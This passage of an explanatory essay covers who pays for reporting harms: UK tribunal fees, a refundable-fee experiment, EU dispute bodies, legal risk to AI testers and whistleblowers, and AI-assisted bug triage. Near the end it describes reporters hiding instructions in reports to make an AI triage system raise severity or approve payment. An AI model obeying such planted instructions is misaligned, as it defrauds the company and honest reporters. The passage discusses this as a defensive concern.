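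Small claims fell disproportionately. Tribunal judges told the ministry that the sharpest falls were in claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay, and in claims that did not ask for money. The share of successful race discrimination claims that won less than £3,000 also fell by three quarters in three years, which fits the judges' account.

A worker with a small claim needed to be much surer of winning than one with a large claim, partly because employers often did not pay. A government study found that even after enforcement action, only 49% of successful claimants received their full award, while 16% received part of it and 35% got nothing. Suppose two workers could each pay £390 to bring a claim, one for £500 and the other for £5,000. If partial payments averaged half the award, winners could expect to collect about 57% of the combined award and refunded fee. The first worker would need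 a 77% chance of winning to break even, and the second only 13%. The fee would therefore deter a fairly strong small claim but not a weak large one, as the model predicts.

The worker most like the parent is one who asks a tribunal to make an employer provide a written statement of the job's terms. A worker who wins gets the document but no money, so paying the £390 fee makes sense only for someone who values the document highly, even if the employer has clearly failed to provide it.

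### Waivers, waiting and revenue

The government offered help with the fees and expected about 77% of claimants to receive some. Very few did at first, and by 2016 only about 29% did. Anyone with £3,000 or more in savings, counting a partner's, had to pay in full whatever their income. A redundancy payment could put someone who had just lost their job over that limit. Many people also did not know about the scheme, or found its forms difficult.

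In October 2015 the government simplified the application for a fee waiver and stopped routinely asking for proof of income. For individuals filing simple claims, 64% of applications succeeded in early 2016, compared with 24% when the fees began. A company that charged for reports and waived the charge for poorer people would also have to choose between checking their incomes and trusting what they said.

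Fees can also change how the accused behaves. Some commentators told the ministry that employers were delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The ministry did not measure how common this was, but employers clearly had an incentive to wait. If a chatbot company knew that most parents would give up when they reached a payment page, it would have less reason to take the first complaint seriously.

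The fees did not raise much either. The government had hoped to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs, but in 2015/16 it collected £8.6 million, or 13%. The tribunals still cost £66 million to run that year, although they were handling two thirds fewer cases.

### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

UNISON, a trade union, brought two legal challenges to the fees, lost both, and lost again in the Court of Appeal. That court accepted that the fees had put off a great many people, but wanted evidence that some of them could not have paid. In July 2017 seven Supreme Court justices unanimously quashed the fees.

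The justices accepted fees in principle and agreed that deterring frivolous claims is a legitimate aim. But they held that a fee is unlawful if it creates a real risk of keeping people from a tribunal. The fee has to be affordable in practice, without requiring people to give up an ordinary standard of living. One example before the court was a couple with two children, with both parents working full time on the minimum wage. Even by the government's estimate, they would have had to spend nothing on clothes or social activities for about a month to save enough to bring a claim.

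The court also held that a fee can block a claim people can afford to bring, by making the claim not worth pursuing. Nobody sensible would pay £390 to pursue £500 without being almost certain of winning and of collecting the money. The government had not shown that lower fees would have raised less money, since they might have brought in many more claims. The higher fee for complex claims was also discriminatory, because it fell more heavily on women.

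The most useful part of the ruling for AI reporting concerns benefits to people outside the case. The government's impact assessment had assumed that tribunal claims have no "positive externalities", meaning benefits to anyone but the people directly involved. Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, called this kind of reasoning untenable. One worker's case settles the law for others, and employers who know that staff can sue are more likely to respect their rights. He wrote that fees designed without counting those benefits were bound to go too far. The parent's report also benefits others, and other families gain more from it than the parent does.

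The comparison has limits. The ruling concerned the right to reach a court, so it would not stop a chatbot developer from charging for complaints. Workers could enforce most employment rights only at a tribunal, whereas the parent could write to a regulator or a newspaper. A £30 charge is also far less than £390. But most workers who filed had a personal grievance and some money to win, which should have made them more willing to pay than the parent.

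### A laboratory test of a refundable fee

A fee can favor good complaints over bad ones under the right conditions. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) describes an experiment in which 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played a simplified version of notice-and-takedown. In each pair, one student played a host and the other a creator whose material had been reported. The students did not know that the game was about copyright. In each round, the host had 15 seconds to judge whether a maze could be solved. "Yes" stood for removing the material and "no" for keeping it up. Half of the mazes could be solved. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze.

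Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the other payoffs imitated the law:

- A removal cost the creator 4 tokens, even if it was wrong.
- Each item that the host wrongly left up added 10 percentage points to its risk of losing everything it had earned over five rounds.
- The creator could protest for 2 tokens. A protest had a 25% chance of taking effect, and then it cost the host 1 token unless the host changed its decision.

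Hosts got worse with experience, making the wrong decision 28% of the time in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15. In the last 15 rounds, 72% of their mistakes were removals of material that should have stayed up, a larger share than in the first 15. Creators learned to contest fewer removals, protesting 20% of them early on and 12% later. In the last 15 rounds, only one protest led a host to change its mind.

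In the second version, a creator whose protest had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal to an outside dispute body, which always ruled correctly. A creator who won received 8 tokens and recovered the 4 lost in the removal, at the host's expense. Creators now contested 44% of removals. They had 97 chances to appeal, took 90 of them and won 58. The share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%. Hosts earned less and creators earned more, but their combined earnings did not change significantly.

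This fee did help sort good complaints from bad ones. About 40% of all removals were wrong, compared with 64% of the removals that creators took to the dispute body. The fee worked because every creator had the same 4 tokens at stake, so only confidence in being right could make one more willing to pay than another. Ignoring the cost of the failed protest, paying made sense for anyone with more than about a 42% chance of winning. In the tribunals, one worker might be owed £500 and another £50,000, and that difference outweighed any difference in the strength of their cases.

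The creators could also count on getting their money back if they were right, because the dispute body made no mistakes and its decisions took effect automatically. Real workers faced uncertain law and employers who did not pay. A refundable fee works best when decisions are accurate and refunds are certain, and few people complaining to a chatbot company would have reason to expect that.

Nobody in the experiment played the person who sent the original notice, which is the parent's role. With the dispute body in place, wrongful removals fell from 30% to 19% of hosts' first decisions, but decisions that wrongly left material up rose from 12% to 18%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Creators benefited from this second kind of mistake and had no reason to contest it, so it probably accounted for most of the errors left at the end. If only the accused can appeal, a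 receiver has a new reason to side with the accused.

### Free disputes in the European Union

The European Union has set up a real version of this under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. A user can take a platform's decision to a certified outside body, whether the platform removed the user's own post or refused to remove something the user had reported. The European Commission says this is usually free or cheap for the user, and that the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. A user who loses does not have to repay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

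Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the busiest of the nine bodies now operating, charges users nothing and covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. There were nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. The table shows what the eligible disputes concerned and how often the centre disagreed with the platform when it could see the material.

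| Dispute | Share of eligible disputes | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended the user's account | 44% | 35% |
| Platform removed the user's content | 16% | 52% |
| Platform left up content the user had reported | 39% | 63% |

People who complained for free about content that platforms had left up were right more than half the time, and 70% of the time for hate speech. These disputes are the closest to the parent's, because the platform has turned down the user's report.

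The overall rate depends on which disputes are counted. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it saw the material. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the platform did not supply the material and the centre found for the user by default, so those decisions don't show who was right. If the table's rates held for every eligible dispute, about 6,000 of the 24,000 filings, or a quarter, would have been both eligible and correct. That estimate is rough, since the 35% rate for accounts comes from fewer than 150 cases. A quarter is about the same as HackerOne's rate for bug reports and five times curl's rate in 2025, and users paid nothing to file.

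Many of the other filings were not false. The centre turns away disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, and those that lack necessary information. A person with a hacked account has a genuine complaint but has brought it to the wrong office, and a fee would not have helped them learn which disputes the centre accepts.

Other bodies report similar patterns. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, but many of those also ended without the platform providing the material. Where it carried out a full legal review, the rate was 72.1%. Across all the bodies, platforms lost 52% of the disputes resolved in the first half of 2025, according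 to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

These rates warrant some caution because of who pays for the reviews. Users choose which body hears their dispute, and RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe is now funded by fees it charges social media companies for each case. A body that earns more when more users come to it has a reason to be known as friendly to users. But its certification requires independence, and it sided with the platform in about 65% of the account suspensions it could review, so it does not appear to simply rule for whoever complains.

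### Has free access led to overuse?

Growth has been fast, but the total is still small. Platforms' internal appeals are also free, and Pingen reports that users contested 165 million decisions that way and won about 30% of the time. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the period as two years, so in an average year the Appeals Centre received about one dispute for every 3,400 internal appeals. Part of the reason is that few people know the bodies exist. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, a member of the Appeals Centre's staff recalls that most Europeans had never heard of them when the centre opened, and that it received 23 cases on its first day.

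The platforms have objected more about privacy and scope than about the number of complaints. YouTube said that the Appeals Centre lacked the safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. In the ODS Network's *Position Paper Request for Regulatory Guidance* (2026), the dispute bodies complain that platforms label many cases as "behaviour" to avoid taking part, even when the behaviour consists of sharing information. Hungary's dispute body charges users a nominal fee, but it accepts only disputes in Hungarian, so its caseload would not show the effect of the fee.

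The model explains why free filing has not attracted many speculators here. Users who win receive no prize and only get back an account or a post, or have someone else's post removed. A rival firm, however, could use a dispute to press for the removal of a competitor's post, and a free process would not discourage it. Outside review gives some protection, because the rival would have to persuade the reviewer as well as the platform.

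Making platforms pay has worked less well in practice than in the laboratory. Laboratory hosts paid when they were wrong, so they could save money by deciding more carefully. At the Appeals Centre, a platform owes a fee for every case, including those it wins, so it can save money only by attracting fewer disputes. The decisions are also not binding, so a free and mostly accurate process does little for a user if the company ignores the result. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' findings in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

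Article 21 covers platforms where users publish content, so a chatbot's private answer to one teenager probably falls outside it. A similar body for chatbot complaints would need more evidence from the company. A dispute body can compare a post with the platform's published rules, but to judge the parent's complaint it would need the whole conversation, some medical knowledge and perhaps repeated tests of the chatbot. The company holds most of that evidence. Platforms have usually failed to hand over even the single post that led to a suspension, so a rule for chatbots would have to make withholding the record more expensive than supplying it.

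## What legal risk does to honest reporters

People who test an AI system and report what they find may face a lawsuit, a closed account or, rarely, a prosecution. Unlike workers who went to a British employment tribunal, who knew the fee before they filed, they can seldom tell how likely any of these is. A parent who questions a system repeatedly would have a more useful report but would also face more risk.

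### Where the risk comes from

Companies' terms of service are the most common source of legal risk. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned "platform abuse", which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers have to try this to test whether the safeguards work, and the paper concludes that the terms prohibit such tests whatever their purpose. Anthropic also bans generating misleading medical content, so someone who gets its chatbot to give dangerous advice about a prescribed drug, in order to report it, has arguably broken that rule.

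The rules can also be hard to work out. Google spreads its terms over several documents, and companies change theirs irregularly. OpenAI forbids national security uses without its approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. xAI's terms send disputes to Texas, and DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou, China. The study covers only the documents, so it shows what companies could object to, not how often they do.

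A tester who breaks the terms breaches a contract, but the company may also argue that the tester no longer had permission to use its computers. That would bring in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which can lead to a criminal charge as well as a lawsuit. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, note that this law is a particular worry with products that run partly on somebody else's computers. Most chatbots run this way. A manufacturer's lawyers had threatened one researcher in their survey with several lawsuits and with arrest under the Act.

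Congress wrote section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, to protect publishers from piracy, but companies have also used it against people studying security. In 2001 a threat under the section led Princeton researchers to withdraw a paper that a conference had already accepted.

A company can close an account without going to court. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that researchers who depend on a company for data may publish less because they fear losing access. If the company closes the account, the parent could also lose the conversation that proves the complaint.

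Some bounties and some permissions to test come with confidentiality clauses that bar the reporter from publishing. If the company does nothing, the reporter has lost their main fallback and can only keep sending reminders. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports on a survey of 414 security researchers by a working group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration brought together. More than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because the company missed a deadline for responding.

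Sexual images of children are the most dangerous evidence to handle, because good intentions may be no defence. Longpre and colleagues warn that even submitting one as proof may be illegal, and that image and video generators are especially prone to producing them. Someone who suspects a generator of producing them cannot safely check. Google directs people with such reports to a separate public form for illegal content.

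### Surveys of security researchers

The two main attempts to measure the effect of legal risk are about ten years old and concern ordinary software. NTIA's working group advertised its survey through the press, social media and industry contacts, and published the results in 2016. It asked people what reasons, if any, they had to hesitate when deciding whether to report a flaw, and offered seven answers to tick. The most common, chosen by 60%, was "I am concerned that I may be threatened with legal action."

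In the same survey, 92% of researchers said they generally reported flaws to the company or an intermediary, and only 4% typically told nobody, so most of those who worried about legal threats were still reporting. But the survey attracted people who were already interested in reporting flaws, as the working group acknowledged, and it would have missed anyone whom legal threats had driven out of the field.

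Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked more directly about work that people had abandoned. They emailed 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed the survey. To avoid leading them, the team listed legal worries alongside four other reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of time or data.

| Question or statement | Result |
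|---|---|
| Concern about legal challenges had led them not to study a product | More than 38% agreed |
| "Have you ever feared legal action" because of your research? | 49% yes |
| If so, had the fear "prevented you from engaging in, or prompted you to modify, a research project"? | 53% of those people |
| "Have you ever been threatened with legal action" because of your research? | 22% yes |
| "Have you ever been a named defendant in a court of law" because of it? | 2 people |

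About 24 of the 110 researchers had received a threat, but only two had ended up in court. Even so, more than 15 people described dropping research on a target. One had "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another had destroyed their notes. Half of those threatened strongly agreed that legal worries had made them avoid a product.

Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and those with a bad experience had more reason to respond, so the 38% deterrence rate may be too high. If nobody else on the list had ever been deterred, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 3%. The true rate is probably well inside that range. We can't tell from the survey how many reports companies missed, because each abandoned project could have found several flaws or none.

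A more recent survey suggests that threats are still common. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who responded to online announcements in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. That is more than twice the 2017 figure, but the two surveys recruited respondents differently, so the difference doesn't show that threats have become more common.

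In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who received a legal threat neither withdrew nor changed their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said that fear of threats had affected what they did. That question also covered threats from criminals, so legal fears account for only part of the figure.

There seems to be no comparable survey of people who test AI systems. The nearest thing is an open letter from March 2024, in which more than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for a research safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI. The signatures show that many people in the field consider the risk serious, but not how many of them have kept a flaw to themselves. AI testers are more exposed in one respect than many software researchers, who can buy a product such as a printer and take it apart at home. Someone testing a chatbot usually works on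 the company's computers, through an account the company can watch and close.

### Asking permission first

A cautious tester could ask the company for permission before starting. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tried this with 75 makers of consumer electronics and software. Two established academics and two experienced independent researchers each wrote to some of the companies, asking to test a named product for security flaws.

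By email, 26 of 38 companies replied to the academics, and 6 of 37 replied to the independent researchers. Thirteen companies gave the academics permission, and two gave it to the independent researchers. The academics also followed up by post more thoroughly, but that doesn't explain the gap in email replies. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suggest the gap is because universities have lawyers to defend their staff, and because suing a university looks bad.

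Only 2 of the 15 companies that gave permission attached no conditions. Two wanted a confidentiality agreement, and four wanted control over what the researcher published. Two researchers who had agreed to take part in the study withdrew for fear that companies would retaliate. If a security specialist whose work has appeared in the *New York Times* can barely get an answer, the parent is unlikely to do better.

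### What has changed

Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers "provides a lot of clarity", and her company has pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

Copyright law has changed less. Security researchers have had an exemption from section 1201 since the mid-2010s. In 2024, AI researchers asked for one that would cover testing for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it that October, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and accounts, which an exemption would not change.

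That reasoning partly helps testers, because it implies that section 1201 is not the main obstacle to questioning a chatbot. But it leaves them dependent on companies' voluntary promises, such as HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, for protection from the remaining risks. Such promises may also benefit companies, since HackerOne says a clear statement authorising research may help them show, under some privacy laws, that a tester's access was not a data breach.

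### Employees

An employee of the chatbot's maker could discover the medication problem before any parent did, and would not have to guess how common it was. But employees risk their income by reporting. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

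In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers who see such a case will be afraid to speak up, because retaliation is hard to prove.

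The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI safety staff is legal. New York's law also protects people who report dangers to the public, including significant harm to one person.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, adds two protections. Any employee can report a breach of the law, such as a developer's misleading public statement about catastrophic risks. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also warn about dangers that break no law, and developers may not use contracts to silence them, according to FindLaw's copy of the text. But the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, applies here too, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* specifies that the harm must come from a single incident.

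Suppose an engineer saw from their employer's records that its chatbot was telling hundreds of teenagers to stop taking prescribed drugs, and told a regulator. Even if 60 of the teenagers died, the second protection would not apply, because the deaths would not have happened in a single incident. The engineer would be safer if the advice broke some other law, but would need a lawyer to find out whether it did.

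The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other weaknesses. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, and the California State Assembly's analysis confirms that an amendment removed them from the bill. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. Lawsuits are a more serious deterrent, since employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and the law eases their burden of proof. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and tell their board about the reports every quarter.

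Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would do more for the employee in the example. It would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. Employees who made an honest mistake would keep their protection, much as Cantina returns the deposit of someone whose serious report turns out to be wrong. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version. All three were still proposals in late August.

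European employees are somewhat better protected, at least on paper. The EU's whistleblower directive protects relatives as well as the person who reports, which matters when couples work in the same industry. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act, but a dangerous answer from a chatbot may not be a breach.

### What legal risk prevents

Companies have good reasons to keep their legal rights. A careless tester can disrupt a service, see other customers' conversations or publish a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it. One company that agreed to testing in the 2017 study told the researcher never to touch anyone else's data. A lawyer for another company would not recommend giving permission without knowing more about what the researcher would publish and how much say the company would have.

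In a chatbot's logs, a researcher testing whether it will explain how to make a poison looks the same as someone who wants to poison somebody. If legal protection covered anyone who claimed to be doing research, a would-be poisoner could use that claim as an excuse. This is a strong argument for limiting protection to people who meet conditions a poisoner would not, such as reporting their findings promptly.

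A company could also mistake an honest report for extortion. Someone who finds a way to extract customers' conversations from a chatbot could demand $50,000 to keep quiet. A nervous company might see the same threat in a message from a legitimate reporter who asks whether it pays for flaws and mentions plans to publish in 90 days. The Justice Department's policy does not protect people who look for flaws in order to extort money. In NTIA's survey, only 15% of researchers expected any payment for a report, which suggests that few have money in mind.

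Legal risk makes some people more careful. In the 2017 survey, one researcher said they always got written consent before doing anything, and another said they considered the likely legal consequences before choosing a project. Companies would see both as proof that legal risk works as a deterrent.

Lawsuits mainly threaten people the company can find. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 74% of the researchers put their names on their published work, whereas extortionists hide their identities. One respondent in 2017 thought living in Russia was enough protection. Companies can also promise not to sue someone for asking a chatbot the same question 500 times and still keep every right to pursue extortion and data theft. The case for legal risk is therefore much stronger for some acts than for others, but most terms of service treat them alike.

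### An unknown threat and a known fee

Like a filing fee, legal risk makes reporting more expensive. The researcher in the earlier example would have paid a fee of up to $500. A 1% chance of a $50,000 legal bill costs $500 on average, so it would cancel the researcher's expected profit as a $500 fee would.

For most people the legal risk is worse than the fee, because they could afford to lose $500 but not $50,000. Economists often assume that losing a given share of your savings hurts about equally whether you are rich or poor. On that assumption, a researcher with $60,000 in savings would pay about $1,070 to remove the risk, while a security company with $10 million would pay about $501. The same risk is therefore like a fee about twice as high for the researcher.

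The researcher also doesn't know that the chance of being sued is 1%. It might be one in 10,000, which would make the average cost $5, or one in 20, which would make it $2,500. A filing fee can be waived for poorer people or refunded when a report is valid. Anyone can also decide whether a known fee is worth paying, but nobody can make that calculation for a lawsuit without knowing the odds.

Legal risk also deters the wrong people. A deposit costs most to people whose reports are wrong, whereas legal risk falls on people who did the testing. A speculator who pastes AI output into a bounty form has usually tested nothing, so has broken no terms of service and has no reason to fear legal action. The risk may well be greatest for those who found something embarrassing, because a company has little reason to threaten someone whose report it can reject.

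A lawyer could narrow the range of estimates of the legal risk, but two hours of advice at $400 an hour would cost $800, more than the researcher expected to gain from the report. An academic can often ask the university's lawyers for free, and a security company can spread the cost over many reports. People without either option have to guess, and a cautious person will assume the risk is near the top of the range.

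Doe and Whittaker found that 73% of the people who had received legal threats had consulted a lawyer, and self-employed researchers seemed about as likely to have done so as employed ones. But 62% of the researchers in the survey had at least seven years' experience, and a first-time reporter may not know which kind of lawyer to call. Some of those who withdrew their work said they had no employer or lawyer to support them. A parent who received a threatening letter would also lack that support, and could end the threat by dropping the complaint.

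## Who should sort the reports, and who should pay for it

Much of the disagreement over who should pay for reporting is about sorting the reports. Even a company that promised never to sue the parent would have to pay somebody to read the complaint. If reading complaints cost almost nothing, there would be little reason to charge reporters, limit how many reports they can send, or forward complaints unread.

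### What it takes to check a report

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* estimates that a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes of a senior security engineer's time. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, well above its usual total for a whole year. At that rate, checking them all would take about 700 to 1,400 hours, enough to occupy one or two engineers for the six months.

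Triage takes longer at Splunk, another software company. An engineer could need two or three hours to get a report from arrival to a proposed verdict, and five or six for a complex one, according to Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*.

The time it takes to find one real flaw is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. If each report takes an hour and 25% are valid, roughly HackerOne's average, a receiver spends four hours per real flaw. If only 5% are valid, roughly curl's rate in 2025, it spends 20 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $400 or $2,000.

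| Time to check one report | Time per true finding, 25% valid | Time per true finding, 5% valid |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Elastic: 30 to 60 minutes | 2 to 4 hours | 10 to 20 hours |
| Splunk: 2 to 3 hours | 8 to 12 hours | 40 to 60 hours |
| Curl in 2025: 1.5 to 12 hours | 6 to 48 hours | 30 to 240 hours |

The calculation assumes that valid and invalid reports take equally long to check, which is only roughly true. An engineer can reject obvious junk in a minute, but a well-written false report may take a weekend. Still, under the formula, a receiver gains as much from a fivefold rise in the share of valid reports as from checking five times faster, provided the share rises because fewer people send bad reports and not because good reporters have given up.

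### Four possible sorters

The accused company usually has the best evidence. It can look up the reported conversation, and it knows how its product is supposed to work. For example, outsiders often tell Elastic that its software can be made to contact other servers, but several of its features do that on purpose. About 40% of the reports Elastic gets about crashing or overloading a service only describe flooding it with thousands of requests, which its rules exclude. An outside sorter would have to learn the company's products and rules.

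But "working as designed" is also a convenient answer to an embarrassing complaint, and it spares the company the cost of a repair. The company usually controls the reporting form too. Meta has promised to make it easier for Europeans to report content on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, but only after the regulator stepped in.

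Many companies pay a bounty platform to sort their reports. *Beyond the Noise*, from HackerOne, says that more than 85% of HackerOne's programmes use its sorting service. The company's *Hai Triage*, which advertises the service, says that 60% to 80% of submissions are invalid. The platform's staff sort reports all day and see the same mistakes at many companies, but they know each product less well than its maker does.

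The accused company is the platform's customer, so the platform has a reason to please it. In a bounty, researchers partly offset this because they can take their work elsewhere if a platform keeps rejecting good reports. The parent will probably report only once and has no such influence. Lee says HackerOne also prioritises new reports based on people's past ones, and nearly every parent would have a new account.

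Volunteers sort reports for many open-source projects and bear the burden themselves. They know the code well and have no shareholders to protect. But they can become exhausted, which is why curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They may also be judging reports about code they wrote.

A public or independent body has less to gain from either verdict. The CERT Coordination Center, for example, belongs to a university institute, and the US agency CISA sponsors it. Such a body can compare complaints about several companies, but it has to ask each company for its records.

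Public sorters also have little capacity compared with the number of people who use chatbots. A CISA official said in August 2026 that the agency's vulnerability response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time, clearly more than it had a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2026) counts 31,835 actionable reports since the US Defense Department's disclosure programme began. But the department sorts reports about its own systems, so it has better access to the evidence than CERT has, and more reason to be defensive.

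| Sorter | Who bears the cost | Skill | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused company | The company | Knows the product and holds the records | Avoids repairs and embarrassment by rejecting |
| Paid platform | Usually the accused company | Experienced, but knows each product less well | Wants to keep the company as a customer |
| Volunteers | The volunteers, in unpaid time | Often expert in their own project | May be judging their own work |
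| Public or independent body | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Sees many companies but lacks their records | Small, unless its funding depends on the verdict |

### Letting AI do the sorting

AI has made reports easy to write, and receivers now use it to check them with less effort. Elastic's system runs on Anthropic's Claude and assesses each report in eight stages, which include checking who could realistically exploit the flaw and whether that person already has the same access legitimately. A separate AI review then scores the report before seeing the first conclusion. If the two fundamentally disagree, the system sends the report straight to an engineer.

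At this point, the system recommends rejecting about 70% of reports. For the others, it may set up a copy of the product on a temporary machine and try the steps in the report. The process costs about $2 for a typical report. If 5% of reports are valid, that is $40 per true finding, compared with $1,000 to $2,000 if engineers do all the work at Elastic's usual pace and earn $100 an hour. An engineer still makes the final decision. If that took five minutes a report, the cost per true finding would rise to about $207, still a large saving.

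Nitu built a similar system at Splunk and found it up to 20 times faster than sorting by hand. The system posts a proposed verdict to the company's internal records, where an engineer can change it. HackenProof lets customers choose how much to automate, including an option in which a person reviews every report.

The most important number for the parent would be the share of valid reports that an AI system wrongly rejects, and none of these companies appears to publish it. Elastic reports that its system's decisions matched its engineers' on 85% of 764 past reports, but the match rate is a poor measure when most reports are invalid. A program that rejected every report would never find a flaw, yet it would match the engineers 75% of the time if 25% of reports were valid and 95% of the time if 5% were.

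Two other figures from Elastic allow a rough estimate of how many valid reports the system missed. On a test sample of 300 past reports, it reached the same verdict as the engineers 84% of the time, and the engineers had accepted 68% of the reports it accepted. If a quarter of the sample was valid, then out of every 100 reports the system accepted 25, of which 17 were valid, and rejected 8 valid ones, so it missed about a third of the real flaws. If 30% of the sample was valid, it missed only about one in eight. Elastic does not say what share was valid, so the true miss rate could be low or alarmingly high.

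Even this estimate assumes the engineers were always right. If an engineer wrongly closed a report in 2023 and the AI rejects it again, the test counts that as a success. Elastic also tells its system how often the company has accepted each type of report, and the system requires stronger evidence for types that were rarely accepted. This improved accuracy more than any other change, but it could also preserve old mistakes. If a chatbot company had always dismissed complaints about medical advice, an AI sorter calibrated on its records would require especially strong evidence for the parent's complaint.

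Elastic argues that errors affect efficiency, not safety, because a person reviews every report before the company acts. This holds only if the reviewer looks hard at the rejections. An engineer who has seen 50 sensible recommendations to reject may approve the next one after reading a few lines. Nitu designed Splunk's system with this danger in mind. It labels a report a duplicate or a false alarm only if it finds positive proof, and otherwise leaves the case open. Nitu also distrusts claims of "99% confidence" that do not explain what was measured, and tracks how often Splunk reopens cases but does not publish the rate.

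Even a small error rate among rejections can mean losing a large share of the valid reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are valid and the AI rejects 950. If only 1% of those rejections are wrong, the company has lost 9 or 10 of its 50 valid reports, nearly a fifth. The company could estimate the error rate by having engineers recheck a random sample of rejections from scratch. Rechecking 500 at an hour each would cost $50,000, which is expensive for an open-source project but trivial for a large AI developer.

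AI sorting also lets dishonest reporters hide instructions in a report that tell the AI to raise the report's severity or approve a payment. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, so its AI cannot reply to reporters or close cases itself. A service that let AI decide alone would need other defences.

### Vetted reporters in Europe

Sorting would also cost less if someone checked claims before they reached the company. Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise in recognising particular kinds of illegal content. The platform still decides whether to remove the content.

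Only organisations based in the EU can apply for the status, so the parent could not apply but could ask a trusted flagger for help. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an applicant must show expertise, independence from the platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Trusted flaggers must publish a report every year on their notices and what the platforms did about them. Regulators can withdraw the status from organisations whose notices are inaccurate.

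The number of trusted flaggers rose from 46 in autumn 2025 to 90, in 22 countries, by 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*. The flaggers include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, financial supervisors and private anti-piracy firms. Platforms had run similar schemes voluntarily for years. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, describes a study that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms.

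The law gives trusted flaggers priority but no funding. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven of them. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another had no budget for the work, so its staff fitted it around their other duties. One interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied because the work was unpaid. The sample is small, and people with complaints may have been keener to talk. Still, a trade body can charge its members for flagging, while a charity for an overlooked group often cannot, so relying on unpaid work affects which harms get an expert reporter.

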